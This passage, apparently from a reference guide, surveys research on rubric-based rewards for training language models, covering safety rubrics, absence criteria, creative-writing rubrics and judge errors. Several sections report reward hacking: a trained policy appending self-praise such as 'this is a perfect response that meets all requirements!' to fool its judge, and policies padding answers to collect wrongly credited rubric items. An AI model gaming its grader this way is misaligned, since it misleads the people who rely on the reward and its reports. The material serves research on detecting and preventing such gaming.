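In RubricBench, human-written rubrics make the largest difference on safety prompts. The next table shows how often judges chose the answer that people preferred.

| What the judge used | Accuracy on safety pairs |
|---|---|
| No rubric (GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2) | 33–34% |
| Model-written rubrics (eight combinations of method and judge) | 25–39% |
| No rubric (FARE, a model trained as a judge) | 64% |
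| Human-written rubrics (four combinations) | 89–95% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize the results for model-written rubrics as about 25–30%, although five of the eight combinations scored above 31%. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2, writing a rubric made little difference to accuracy on these pairs.

In one example, a user requests a graphic, fetishistic story about a real celebrity. The human-written rubric requires a short, respectful refusal. The model-written rubric requires the dialogue and physical details that the user listed, and has no item about whether to comply. A refusal would therefore score close to zero on the second rubric.

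Only about 80 of the pairs concern safety, so chance could shift an accuracy by roughly ten points in either direction, but the gap between human and model-written rubrics is about 50 points or more. A bigger concern is that Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result on the safety section of another benchmark, RM-Bench. A judge using rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote from the prompt alone chose correctly in 89.9% of pairs, its best result on any of nine test sets. Chen and colleagues describe the neglect of feasibility and safety as systematic, but the evidence they cite is RubricBench.

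Safety accuracy on RM-Bench fell with more elaborate rubrics, to 80.9% with RRD, which splits broad items into finer ones, and to 66–75% with three small models trained to write rubrics. This may be because a refusal fails more items when the rubric lists more helpful details, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Some of the gap may come from the instructions researchers gave the models, and not only from what the models missed. For the OpenRubrics method, Zhang and colleagues told the model to write a checklist for judging whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives". An item that rewards refusal would contradict this instruction. The human annotators' guidelines included safety as a category and called for unstated requirements.

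### What an answer should not contain

A rubric can cover everything an answer should include without checking what else the answer contains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how rubrics divide their weight between presence and absence criteria. They had a language model classify 12,956 items from the model-written RubricHub rubrics for 500 prompts, and did the same for the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench.

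| What the item checks | Type | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific claim | Presence | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| A list of several things | Presence | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Style or tone | Presence | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| A disclaimer or safety advice | Presence | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Something the answer must avoid | Absence | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| Freedom from false statements | Absence | 3.6% | 7.8% |
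| Other | Neither | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Presence criteria, which list things an answer should include, carry 90.2% of the weight in the model-written rubrics and 76.1% in the physicians' rubrics. Absence criteria, which list things it should leave out, carry 8.6% and 22.5%. Physicians also gave most of the weight to presence criteria, so part of the imbalance probably comes from the checklist form itself.

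The remaining difference may not result from using a model to write the rubrics. The two sets of rubrics cover different prompts, and HealthBench's writers could assign negative points to faults, while all the RubricHub items that Mahmoud and colleagues used have positive weights. Allowing negative points may encourage writers to think of faults.

A rubric doesn't need to give equal weight to what an answer should contain and what it should avoid, because a good medical reply consists largely of the right advice. But most criteria that check for the right content can be met by an answer that is also full of mistakes. Yang and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks. Rubrics can miss needless length and stale phrasing in the same way.

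An item such as "contains no false statements" would in principle cover the mistake about Asia, but it isn't self-contained, because the judge would need to know the facts. A more specific item, such as "does not place Paris outside Europe", is easy to check, but the rubric writer has to foresee the mistake.

Pitfall items make up 13.1% of the items in Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics and about 16% of the total training weight. But many pitfall items only repeat that something should be present, so they are a weaker remedy than they appear. The rubric-writing instructions themselves pair an Essential item for stating that the answer is (B) with a pitfall for not identifying (B).

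Training without the pitfall items left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting the mistakes that matter most, but they didn't test this explanation. The pitfall items may also have duplicated other items. Or nearly every sampled answer may have avoided the faults, in which case the items would have cancelled out in GRPO. HealthBench also gives three quarters of its weight to presence criteria, so its score may change little when answers contain fewer errors. The unchanged score is therefore weak evidence about absence criteria in general. Increasing the weight of existing absence criteria may not be enough, since *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this barely helped.

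### Specialist facts, loose wording and needless strictness

A rubric writer that lacks a specialist fact may still write an item on the right subject but leave out the fact. For example, without the reference answer to the bicarbonate question, it might write "recommends a safe initial dose" instead of "recommends about 150 mEq". A judge that doesn't know the safe dose could then pass almost any number.

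Yang and colleagues distinguish this kind of loosely worded criterion from a missing one. Their example is an item that requires a definition of convergence but doesn't say what the definition is, so an answer with a wrong definition passes. A loose criterion can be fixed by rewording it, without adding an item. When Yang and colleagues had a model repair its rubrics, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 62.1% to 73.6%. The average rubric grew only from 4.36 items to 4.66, so much of the improvement apparently came from rewriting items rather than adding them.

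Gunjal and colleagues tested how much a reference answer helps when writing a rubric. They took about 3,000 clinician-approved HealthBench answers and used OpenAI's o3 to make a worse version of each, for example by removing a dose or adding a subtle error. Judges picked the original more often with a rubric than without one, and more often still if the rubric writer had seen a reference answer. However, the reference was apparently the approved answer itself. A rubric based on that answer would favour it over a damaged copy, so the test probably overstates the benefit for new answers.

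Model-written items can also be too strict about things that don't matter. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the model that rated each item's necessity also rated its rigidity, for 732 model-written and 574 human-written items. An item that demands an exact phrase or a particular format gets the highest rigidity rating.

| Measure | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average necessity | 3.68 | 3.83 |
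| Average rigidity | 3.39 | 3.26 |
| Items with the highest rigidity | 12.8% | 7.7% |
| Items rated rigid but unnecessary | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Correlation between rigidity and necessity | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The averages are close, but people were more likely to be strict about what mattered. This may be partly because a senior reviewer had removed non-essential items from the human rubrics. The ratings also depend on one model's assessment of what users need.

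The bicarbonate rubric contains an item of this kind. It requires the answer to incorporate the patient's carbon dioxide and bicarbonate levels, but the dose formula uses only the base deficit and body weight. The reference answer never mentions those two levels, so a strict judge would fail it on this item. Such items take weight away from what matters and can penalize an answer for leaving out something the patient doesn't need.

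### Why do rubric writers miss these things?

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that desirable content is easier to list than errors. A good answer to a medical question might need ten facts, but it could go wrong in too many ways to list. This argument is plausible and fits the physicians' own preference for presence criteria, but it is still a conjecture because nobody has measured how hard each kind of item is to write.

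A second possible cause is that the rubric writer copies the reference answer and so repeats its omissions. Six of the seven items in the bicarbonate rubric closely follow the reference answer, and the rubric and the answer both leave out repeating the blood tests before giving more bicarbonate. But only one item in the boric acid rubric could have come from its one-sentence reference. Copying is therefore likely when the reference is detailed, but two examples are too few to tell how often it happens. Copying also can't explain the failures in RubricBench and *ImpossibleRubrics*, where the rubric writer had no reference answer.

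Qin and colleagues tested whether the failures came from a missing instruction. They told three models to make the rubric reward faithful handling of the evidence, without hinting that the question might be unanswerable. On the 45 harder tasks, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet's drop was clearly larger than chance would explain, and even that is uncertain after allowing for three comparisons. The instruction probably helps somewhat, but most of the failures remained. The researchers didn't check whether the new rubrics were too generous to refusals on answerable questions.

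The best-supported explanation is that the model writes its rubric without examples of answers that exploit it. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write rubrics, and measured how often a judge using the rubrics picked the better of two answers across nine test sets.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1% |
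| Revised after describing possible faults | 71.7% |
| Revised after writing answers that met every item, without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| Revised after writing bad answers that met every item | 77.1% |

Describing possible faults added 1.6 points, while working from concrete bad answers added 7.0. The version that worked from bad answers also used a separate model call to confirm that each fault was real and serious, which may account for some of the gain.

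The same model wrote the rubrics and the bad answers, so it could produce many of the faults that its first drafts missed. Writing a rubric from the prompt alone didn't elicit them. However, the model produced these faults before any policy was trained. A policy may develop others over thousands of training steps, and the experiment doesn't measure how many of those the rubric writer could have covered in advance.

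## Can a checklist recognise good writing?

Concrete bad answers helped Yang and colleagues' rubric writer find faults that its first drafts had missed. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta used good examples instead in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They compared model writing with expert human writing and revised the rubric writer's instructions until the rubrics favoured the expert writing.

In their main task, the researchers remove the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a published computer science paper, and a model writes a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. Without a rubric, they chose the model's section over the original in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons. With ordinary model-written rubrics, the model's section scored higher every time.

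The rubrics failed because they listed content. The rubric writer saw the rest of the paper and turned its claims, methods and results into presence criteria. A section could meet most of these by summarizing the whole paper, becoming what the researchers call a "mini-paper". Human authors leave most of that detail to other sections, so their sections lost points for each sensible omission. The rubric could therefore reward the worse section even if every item was true and relevant to the paper.

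### Learning criteria from expert writing

Li and colleagues didn't retrain the rubric writer. They changed only its instructions, using 52 sections from 13 papers, with eight papers for making revisions and five for checking them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the rubrics and the competing sections, and also judged them. Another model, Kimi K2.6, revised the instructions. Each iteration had four steps:

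1. The rubric writer reads a paper with one section missing and writes a rubric for that section.
2. The judge scores the author's section and the model's section against the rubric.
3. The researchers subtract the model's score from the author's and average this gap over the examples.
4. Kimi K2.6 receives the instructions, the gap and the examples that went wrong, and proposes instructions that should widen the gap.

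The researchers told Kimi to widen the gap through real differences in quality and not through superficial signs of human authorship. They also capped the length of the instructions, so Kimi had to merge criteria instead of adding more. After seven iterations, they kept the best version.

On the five papers held back for checking, the gap (the authors' average mark minus the model's) began at −4.2 points, turned positive at iteration 4 and peaked at +2.76 at iteration 5. Most of the change came from lower marks for the model, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the authors' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

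The new rubrics reward a section for serving its own purpose without retelling the paper, selecting material carefully, being concise, and using precise details that belong in that section. These criteria are nearly the same for every paper, which seems to conflict with the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, where general criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. A likely reason is that a medical answer has to supply particular facts, while here the writer already has the facts and has to choose among them.

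A rubric trained this way might learn only to recognise human text. To check, Li and colleagues sorted papers by the quality of their writing and compared the authors' sections with GPT-5.6's. The authors' sections scored 1.39 points higher in the best-written papers, 0.95 higher in the middle group and 0.37 higher in the worst, so the rubrics track quality to some extent. But the authors' sections scored higher even in the worst-written papers. This could mean that GPT-5.6 is worse at the task than those authors, or that part of the gap comes from features that mark a text as human without making it better.

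### What training on these rubrics achieved

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 paper sections. After the first round, they repeated the procedure to find rubrics that separated the authors' sections from the newly trained model's, and trained on both sets of rubrics. They used a third set only for testing. GPT-5.6, which had not been the judge during training, scored the results on a scale where the authors' own sections get 10.

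| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round of training raised the score only on the rubrics it used. The score on the second set of rubrics fell by 3.4 points, and the score on the third set didn't change. The second round fixed this, and the model then matched Claude 5.5 Opus on the test rubrics.

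The rubrics in the second column were meant to favour the human authors over a single model, the one from the first round. Seven of the nine untrained models in the comparison scored above 10 on them, again beating the human authors. A rubric fitted to one model's faults is therefore not a general measure of good writing.

The researchers also compared sections for their own papers, without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the trained model's sections to the original Qwen's by 16 to 2, mainly because the original still wrote mini-papers and included needless numbers. This is encouraging, and researchers are well placed to judge sections of their own papers, but these researchers had designed the method and knew what kind of writing it rewarded.

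For fiction, the model continued stories from public-domain books, and the researchers ran a single round. Its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for Claude 5 Opus, although this test used the same kind of rubric as the training. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model by 19 to 1. They criticised the original model for ignoring the author's style and for similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

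The trained model's fiction improved but still differed from the human stories in some basic features of prose. Sentences in the human stories averaged 17 words, while the model's averaged 13 before training and 27 after. The trained model also wrote about half as many paragraphs as the human authors. When the reward also included a small program that compared such features with the human text, the average sentence fell to about 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Counting controls features like these better than a rubric does.

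Training worked less well for Wikipedia sections, where the model received only a title and a heading. Its score rose from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the model or the training judge was too weak. The task also requires facts that a 27-billion-parameter model may not know, and these rubrics can't supply them.

### Training for a style

Rubrics can also describe a writing style. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples. One rubric describes a "plain narrative" style, with short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion. A judge scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5, and the instructions warn against clichés and anything that sounds artificial.

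The researchers illustrate the result with the question of when the model has felt most alive. The original model replied that it has no such moments and asked about the user's. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, writing "My body was a symphony of ache". This answer is less robotic, but the quoted sentence is neither plain nor restrained. The story is also invented, and the rubric has no criterion that penalizes a model for claiming experiences it hasn't had.

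Early in training, the policy learned to raise its reward without writing better answers. Huang and colleagues examined answers with unusually high rewards and wrote a separate defence rubric against the patterns they found. Under this rubric, an answer scores zero if it opens by praising the user's question or if it praises itself, whatever its other merits. They also reduced the extra credit for excelling on a criterion that an answer already meets well, so that the policy couldn't get a high reward from one quality alone. They report that the defence rubric stopped sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs, and that they could then train for longer, but the rubric covers only tricks that someone had already noticed.

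Training only on creativity and empathy also lowered the model's scores on two instruction-following tests, IFEval and Collie, by about 6 points each. The researchers therefore taught instruction following first and creative tasks afterwards. The final model gained 4.1 points on Creative Writing v3 and 4.5 on WritingBench, both of which are graded by models, but lost 1.9 on IFEval. Huang and colleagues also collected human ratings at scale, but report only that the benchmarks didn't consistently reflect them.

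### Do human readers prefer the results?

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on creative writing from raters outside the research team. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to write stories of up to 4,000 words, using prompts derived from 1,388 published stories. People designed the rubric, which is the same for every prompt. A story can earn up to 100 points for six qualities, such as pacing, character and voice, and lose up to 151 for ten kinds of fault. Most model-written rubrics offer more points for qualities than they deduct for faults.

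Published stories rank fairly high under this rubric. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, they scored 68.7, above every model except GPT-5.4 itself, which scored 72.4. The researchers based some of the penalties on models' writing. For instance, they added a penalty for "overwrought language" after models trained towards the six good qualities produced purple prose.

Two raters each scored 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. Based on comparisons of these scores, with a tie counted as half a win, the trained model had a 67.5% win rate against the original (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%). Its win rate against the untrained Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times as large, was about even at 51.2%. The raters liked the trained model's voice but still found its prose overloaded and sometimes contradictory, so the penalty for overwrought language had not solved that problem.

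The training method also placed a published story in each GRPO group as a high-reward example. This helped a little, since without the published stories the model scored 49.7 on the rubric, compared with 52.1 for the full method and 18.5 before training. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the rubric and the simple penalties for repetition and wrong length, although the human raters saw only the full version.

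*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the method this reference describes, because it uses a model to write a rubric for each prompt. This model lists 15 to 20 qualities, merges them into 5 to 8, and then describes each level of achievement. The policy sees the rubric along with the prompt. Four experts scored the anonymized texts, and the average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

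These ratings are limited evidence because the experts used the same criteria as the model judges, which left them little room to reward a quality that the criteria omitted. Much of the improvement also came before reinforcement learning. On WritingBench, which includes business and legal writing as well as literature, imitating a larger model's best answers raised the smaller model's score from 0.681 to 0.816, and reinforcement learning added another 0.047. Taking care over the rubric did help. When the rubric writer produced its list in a single call, the same training reached only 0.766 instead of 0.863.

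### What does it mean when readers disagree?

A rubric can favour model writing even when people develop it. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined scores for 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four older models, including GPT-4o. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature had helped develop the 100-point rubric, and each scored every essay. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the students' 53.44.

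| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 |
| Formal register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 |
| Creative expression | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 |

Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the gap. The students had the highest average of any source on creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with one model on creative expression. People developed this rubric, so a model's choice of criteria can't explain the result. It suggests a weakness of the checklist form, which makes it easy to award points for things readers can count.

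The study included only six student essays, so it is a case study and can't estimate how students compare with models in general. Before helping with the rubric, the readers had learned who wrote an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. Their ideas about machine writing may have affected their marks for creativity.

The readers agreed least on the criteria where the students did best. Park and Han measure agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when readers give identical scores and near 0 when their scores have little in common. For the three readers' average scores, it was 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creative content, 0.36 for creative expression and 0.23 for natural phrasing. One reader rated every model above the students on natural phrasing, and another did the reverse. The scale probably reduced agreement further,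 because creative content could earn only 0 or 10, so readers with slightly different opinions could end up ten points apart.

One interpretation is that the quality is real but hard to break into checklist items. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, in which raters agreed closely on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. It also cites Zou and Xu's argument that a rubric's dimensions are fixed in advance, while a creative work can be good in a way nobody anticipated.

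In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) report results consistent with this view. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. Rubrics based on Opus's critiques achieved at most 35% of the gain from training directly on Opus's marks, and separate rubrics for each prompt achieved almost none of it. A judge fine-tuned on the full critiques achieved about 80% of the gain, and all of it when given more critiques. However, the fine-tuned judge learned from far more critiques than the rubrics drew on, and a weak judge applied the rubrics. The expert was also a single model, so the experiment can't show whether human experts share a standard.

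The other interpretation is that readers share no standard that a reward could track. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes disagreement as a structural property of creative evaluation, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that the true ranking of creative texts isn't always well defined. Asking a judge many times removes chance variation in its answers but doesn't resolve differences in taste between readers.

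Other agreement figures don't clearly favour either view. If creativity were real but hard to itemise, readers should agree more about a whole text than about its parts. In *CLIN* (2026), five people rated short Persian literary texts. The agreement figure for their averaged ratings was 0.49 for overall creativity, which is higher than for originality (0.40) but lower than for elaboration (0.56). Originality also isn't always the hardest quality to agree on. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), experts judged stories on pass/fail tests. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance, was about 0.40 for originality and 0.66 for theme, but only 0.27 for coherence.

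The work at Meta shows that at least some of what experts do can be itemised. Economy and selection were missing from the first rubrics, and a model found usable criteria for them by comparing examples. Low agreement also doesn't prove that there is nothing to measure. If a single reader's scores have reliability ρ, the average of *k* readers has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For creative content in the Korean essays, ρ was 0.185, so about 18 readers would be needed to reach 0.8. For natural phrasing, ρ was 0.091, so about 40 would be needed. These figures are rough because, with so few essays, the true values of ρ could be zero.

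The two interpretations call for different rewards. If experts share a standard that they can't write down, a developer can train a judge on their examples and critiques, and keep using the rubric for what it checks well. If their tastes differ, averaging ratings from more readers would give a more stable reward, but the policy would learn to write for an average reader. The developer would then have to decide whose taste to train for.

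## How does a model get credit for items it has not met?

Even when a rubric has the right criteria, the judge can mistakenly reward answers that don't meet them. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, and the model began adding remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge into passing its answers.

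In one example, a teacher asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy wrote five jokes, added a note after each one listing the requirements it met, assured the teacher that the set followed the instructions, and then repeated the set with one joke revised. The reward was 1 if the judge passed every item and 0 otherwise, so wrongly passing a single item could change the reward from 0 to 1.

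He and colleagues tried two remedies. They fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728 (1 would be perfect). They also added two items to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and similar clutter, and one requiring a complete last sentence. They report that these items solved the problem, but they give only examples, not counts. In one example, a model trained with the better judge wrote a party invitation with ten exclamation marks when the limit was five.

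### Counting the wrong credits

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often judges give credit wrongly and whether this increases during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using model-written rubrics from RubricHub. In each field they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked answers against the same rubrics but never supplied a reward. A gap between the judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from how they apply the rubric items.

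On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of items in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were items it wrongly credited (10% in medicine and 20% in science) rather than items it wrongly failed (7% and 4%).

The researchers tested each policy on 300 held-out prompts per field after every 25 training steps. They looked at the items that the judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the checkpoint before, and computed

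exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited items

The next table applies this to the bicarbonate question, with invented verdicts on the policy's answers at two successive checkpoints.

| Item | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel members accepting it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicarbonate formula | 1.0 | met | met | 3 |
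| Dose of about 150 mEq | 1.0 | not met | met | 3 |
| Reason for partial correction | 0.7 | met | met | 0 |
| Step-by-step calculation | 0.7 | not met | met | 1 |
| Patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | not met | met | 0 |
| Severity of the acidosis | 0.3 | not met | not met | 0 |
| Risks of overcorrection | 0.9 | not met | met | 0 |

The judge newly credits four items, with a total weight of 3.3. All three panel members reject the credit for two of them, the patient's values and the risks of overcorrection. These weigh 1.6 together, so the exploitation rate is 1.6/3.3, or about 48%. The credit for the reason for partial correction is also wrong, but it isn't new, so it is left out of the rate. The credit for the calculation is new but doesn't count as wrong, because one panel member accepts it. If two rejections were enough, it would count as wrong and the rate would be 70%.

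With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the weight the policy newly earned came from items that no panel member thought it had met. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The starting rate could be 39%, even though the judge wrongly credited only 10% of medical items, because the untrained policy met few items. If it met 25 out of 100, close to its score from the panel, a judge with these error rates would credit about 18 of those 25 and 10 of the other 75. More than a third of the judge's credits would then be wrong before training.

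The policy trained with the weak judge also made real progress. In medicine, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then levelled off, while its reward from the judge kept rising. HealthBench scores, for which GPT-4.1 graded answers to 1,000 prompts against the physicians' criteria, showed a similar pattern.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
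| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The score with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%, but their listed scores give 19%.) The policy still finished well above its starting point, so the second half of training was mostly wasted but did only modest damage.

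A larger policy didn't prevent the problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel scored both higher than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the item and the explanations from the judge and the panel, then wrote a sentence on why the judge was wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds. The examples below pair items from the bicarbonate rubric with invented answers.

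| Kind of wrong credit | Share | Item | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound item | 36.0% | Identifies and applies the bicarbonate formula | The formula, but without the patient's numbers |
| Something implied but not said | 34.6% | Explains why the first correction is only partial | Advice to correct part of the deficit first, but no reason |
| A match on topic and not on the claim | 29.4% | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Advice to start with a cautious dose, but no amount |

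The instructions told the judge to fail an item if any required part was missing, so many of the compound errors broke an explicit rule. Splitting compound items, as the Rubricon guide recommends, should reduce this error but probably won't eliminate it. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,458 pairs of an item and a model's output, all from research reports and coding sessions. They had removed items that combined several independent conditions, but frontier judges still accepted partial evidence as full compliance. This was one of the judges' two main errors, along with adding requirements that the item didn't contain.

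Telling the judge to be strict isn't a reliable fix either. On the coding sessions, a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Majority voting over repeated verdicts helped, but most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes, because more votes can't correct an error the judge makes every time.

Another possible cause is that the judge in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues checked the whole rubric in one call. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends a separate call for each item, so that the judge's impression of one quality doesn't affect its verdict on another. Using a single call probably made little difference here, since checking the items separately changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points on a sample of medical answers. Separate calls matter more for long material. Peng and colleagues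 found that every judge they tested lost accuracy on coding sessions, often by more than ten points, when it checked four or five items at once.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds of error were nearly the same for both. They also barely changed between fields or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits in how models check rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. This is plausible, but the three kinds are broad, and the same model diagnosed every error, which could make the two judges look more alike than they are.

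A wrong credit given to every answer in a GRPO group cancels out, so a generous judge isn't harmful in itself. The policy gains only if the wrong credit depends on something it can change, such as whether the answer mentions the topic at all. Most of the weight in these rubrics is on presence criteria, so a policy can earn many of these credits by mentioning more topics. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one.

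### Is the panel right, and how good must a judge be?

These results depend on the panel's unanimous rejections being correct, but the panel consists of models. To check it, Mahmoud and colleagues used macro F1 to compare models' verdicts with about 3,200 verdicts from human experts in each field.

| Who gave the verdicts | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
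| The panel's unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| Strong judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Weak judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The weak judge is also worse by the experts' standard, but only by about 4 to 6 points. The strong judge agreed with the experts as closely as the panel members did. When the panel rejects a credit the strong judge gave, the panel may therefore be wrong, so some of the 15–28% may not be judge error. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, but this holds only if those rejections are almost always right.

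Some evidence supports this assumption. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding sessions, so a unanimous mistake should be fairly rare. Panel error also can't easily explain why the exploitation rate rose with the weak judge, because the same panel graded every checkpoint. But the experts had graded answers from GPT-4 models under other rubrics, and the panel may be less accurate on answers from a policy that has learned to get high scores from a judge.

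The researchers also ran each configuration with only one random seed, so any difference between two runs could be partly due to chance. But the weak judge's rate rose in both fields and at all three policy sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, are less concerned about judge quality. They used a range of judges to train Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters on expert-written rubrics from HealthBench and PRBench. Three frontier models then scored the results. A judge's agreement with those three models did not reliably predict how well it would train a policy. On the hard HealthBench prompts, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 of 0.76 and Gemma 4 31B had 0.83, but each trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to a score of 0.34. Qwen3 8B also had an F1 of about 0.76, but when it judged its own training,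 the policy ended up worse than it started. Low agreement was still a warning sign, as LFM2 24B, with an F1 of 0.54, trained the smallest policy to well below its starting score.

Training length may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps, and at step 100 the policies in the other study were still close, at 0.255 with the weak judge and 0.266 with the strong one. Plesner and colleagues also didn't test for reward hacking. They measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, which can't show what errors a policy will learn to trigger.

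Developers will keep using cheap judges because the price difference is so large. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, although the Opus set-up also checked items one at a time. A developer who uses a cheap judge needs a way to notice when the reward no longer tracks quality.

### A warning signal from the policy itself

Running a panel of three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable the tokens of those answers are under the same policy, once with the rubric in the instructions and once with the prompt alone:

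gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

For example, if the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. A typical token of the answer has a probability of about 0.41 without the rubric and 0.61 with it. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

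This works because the policy writes answers that fit the rubric much better when it can read it. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. The gap therefore measures the distance to a good and fairly stable target.

The correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs. Any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint. The training reward therefore gave no indication of when to stop training with the weak judge.

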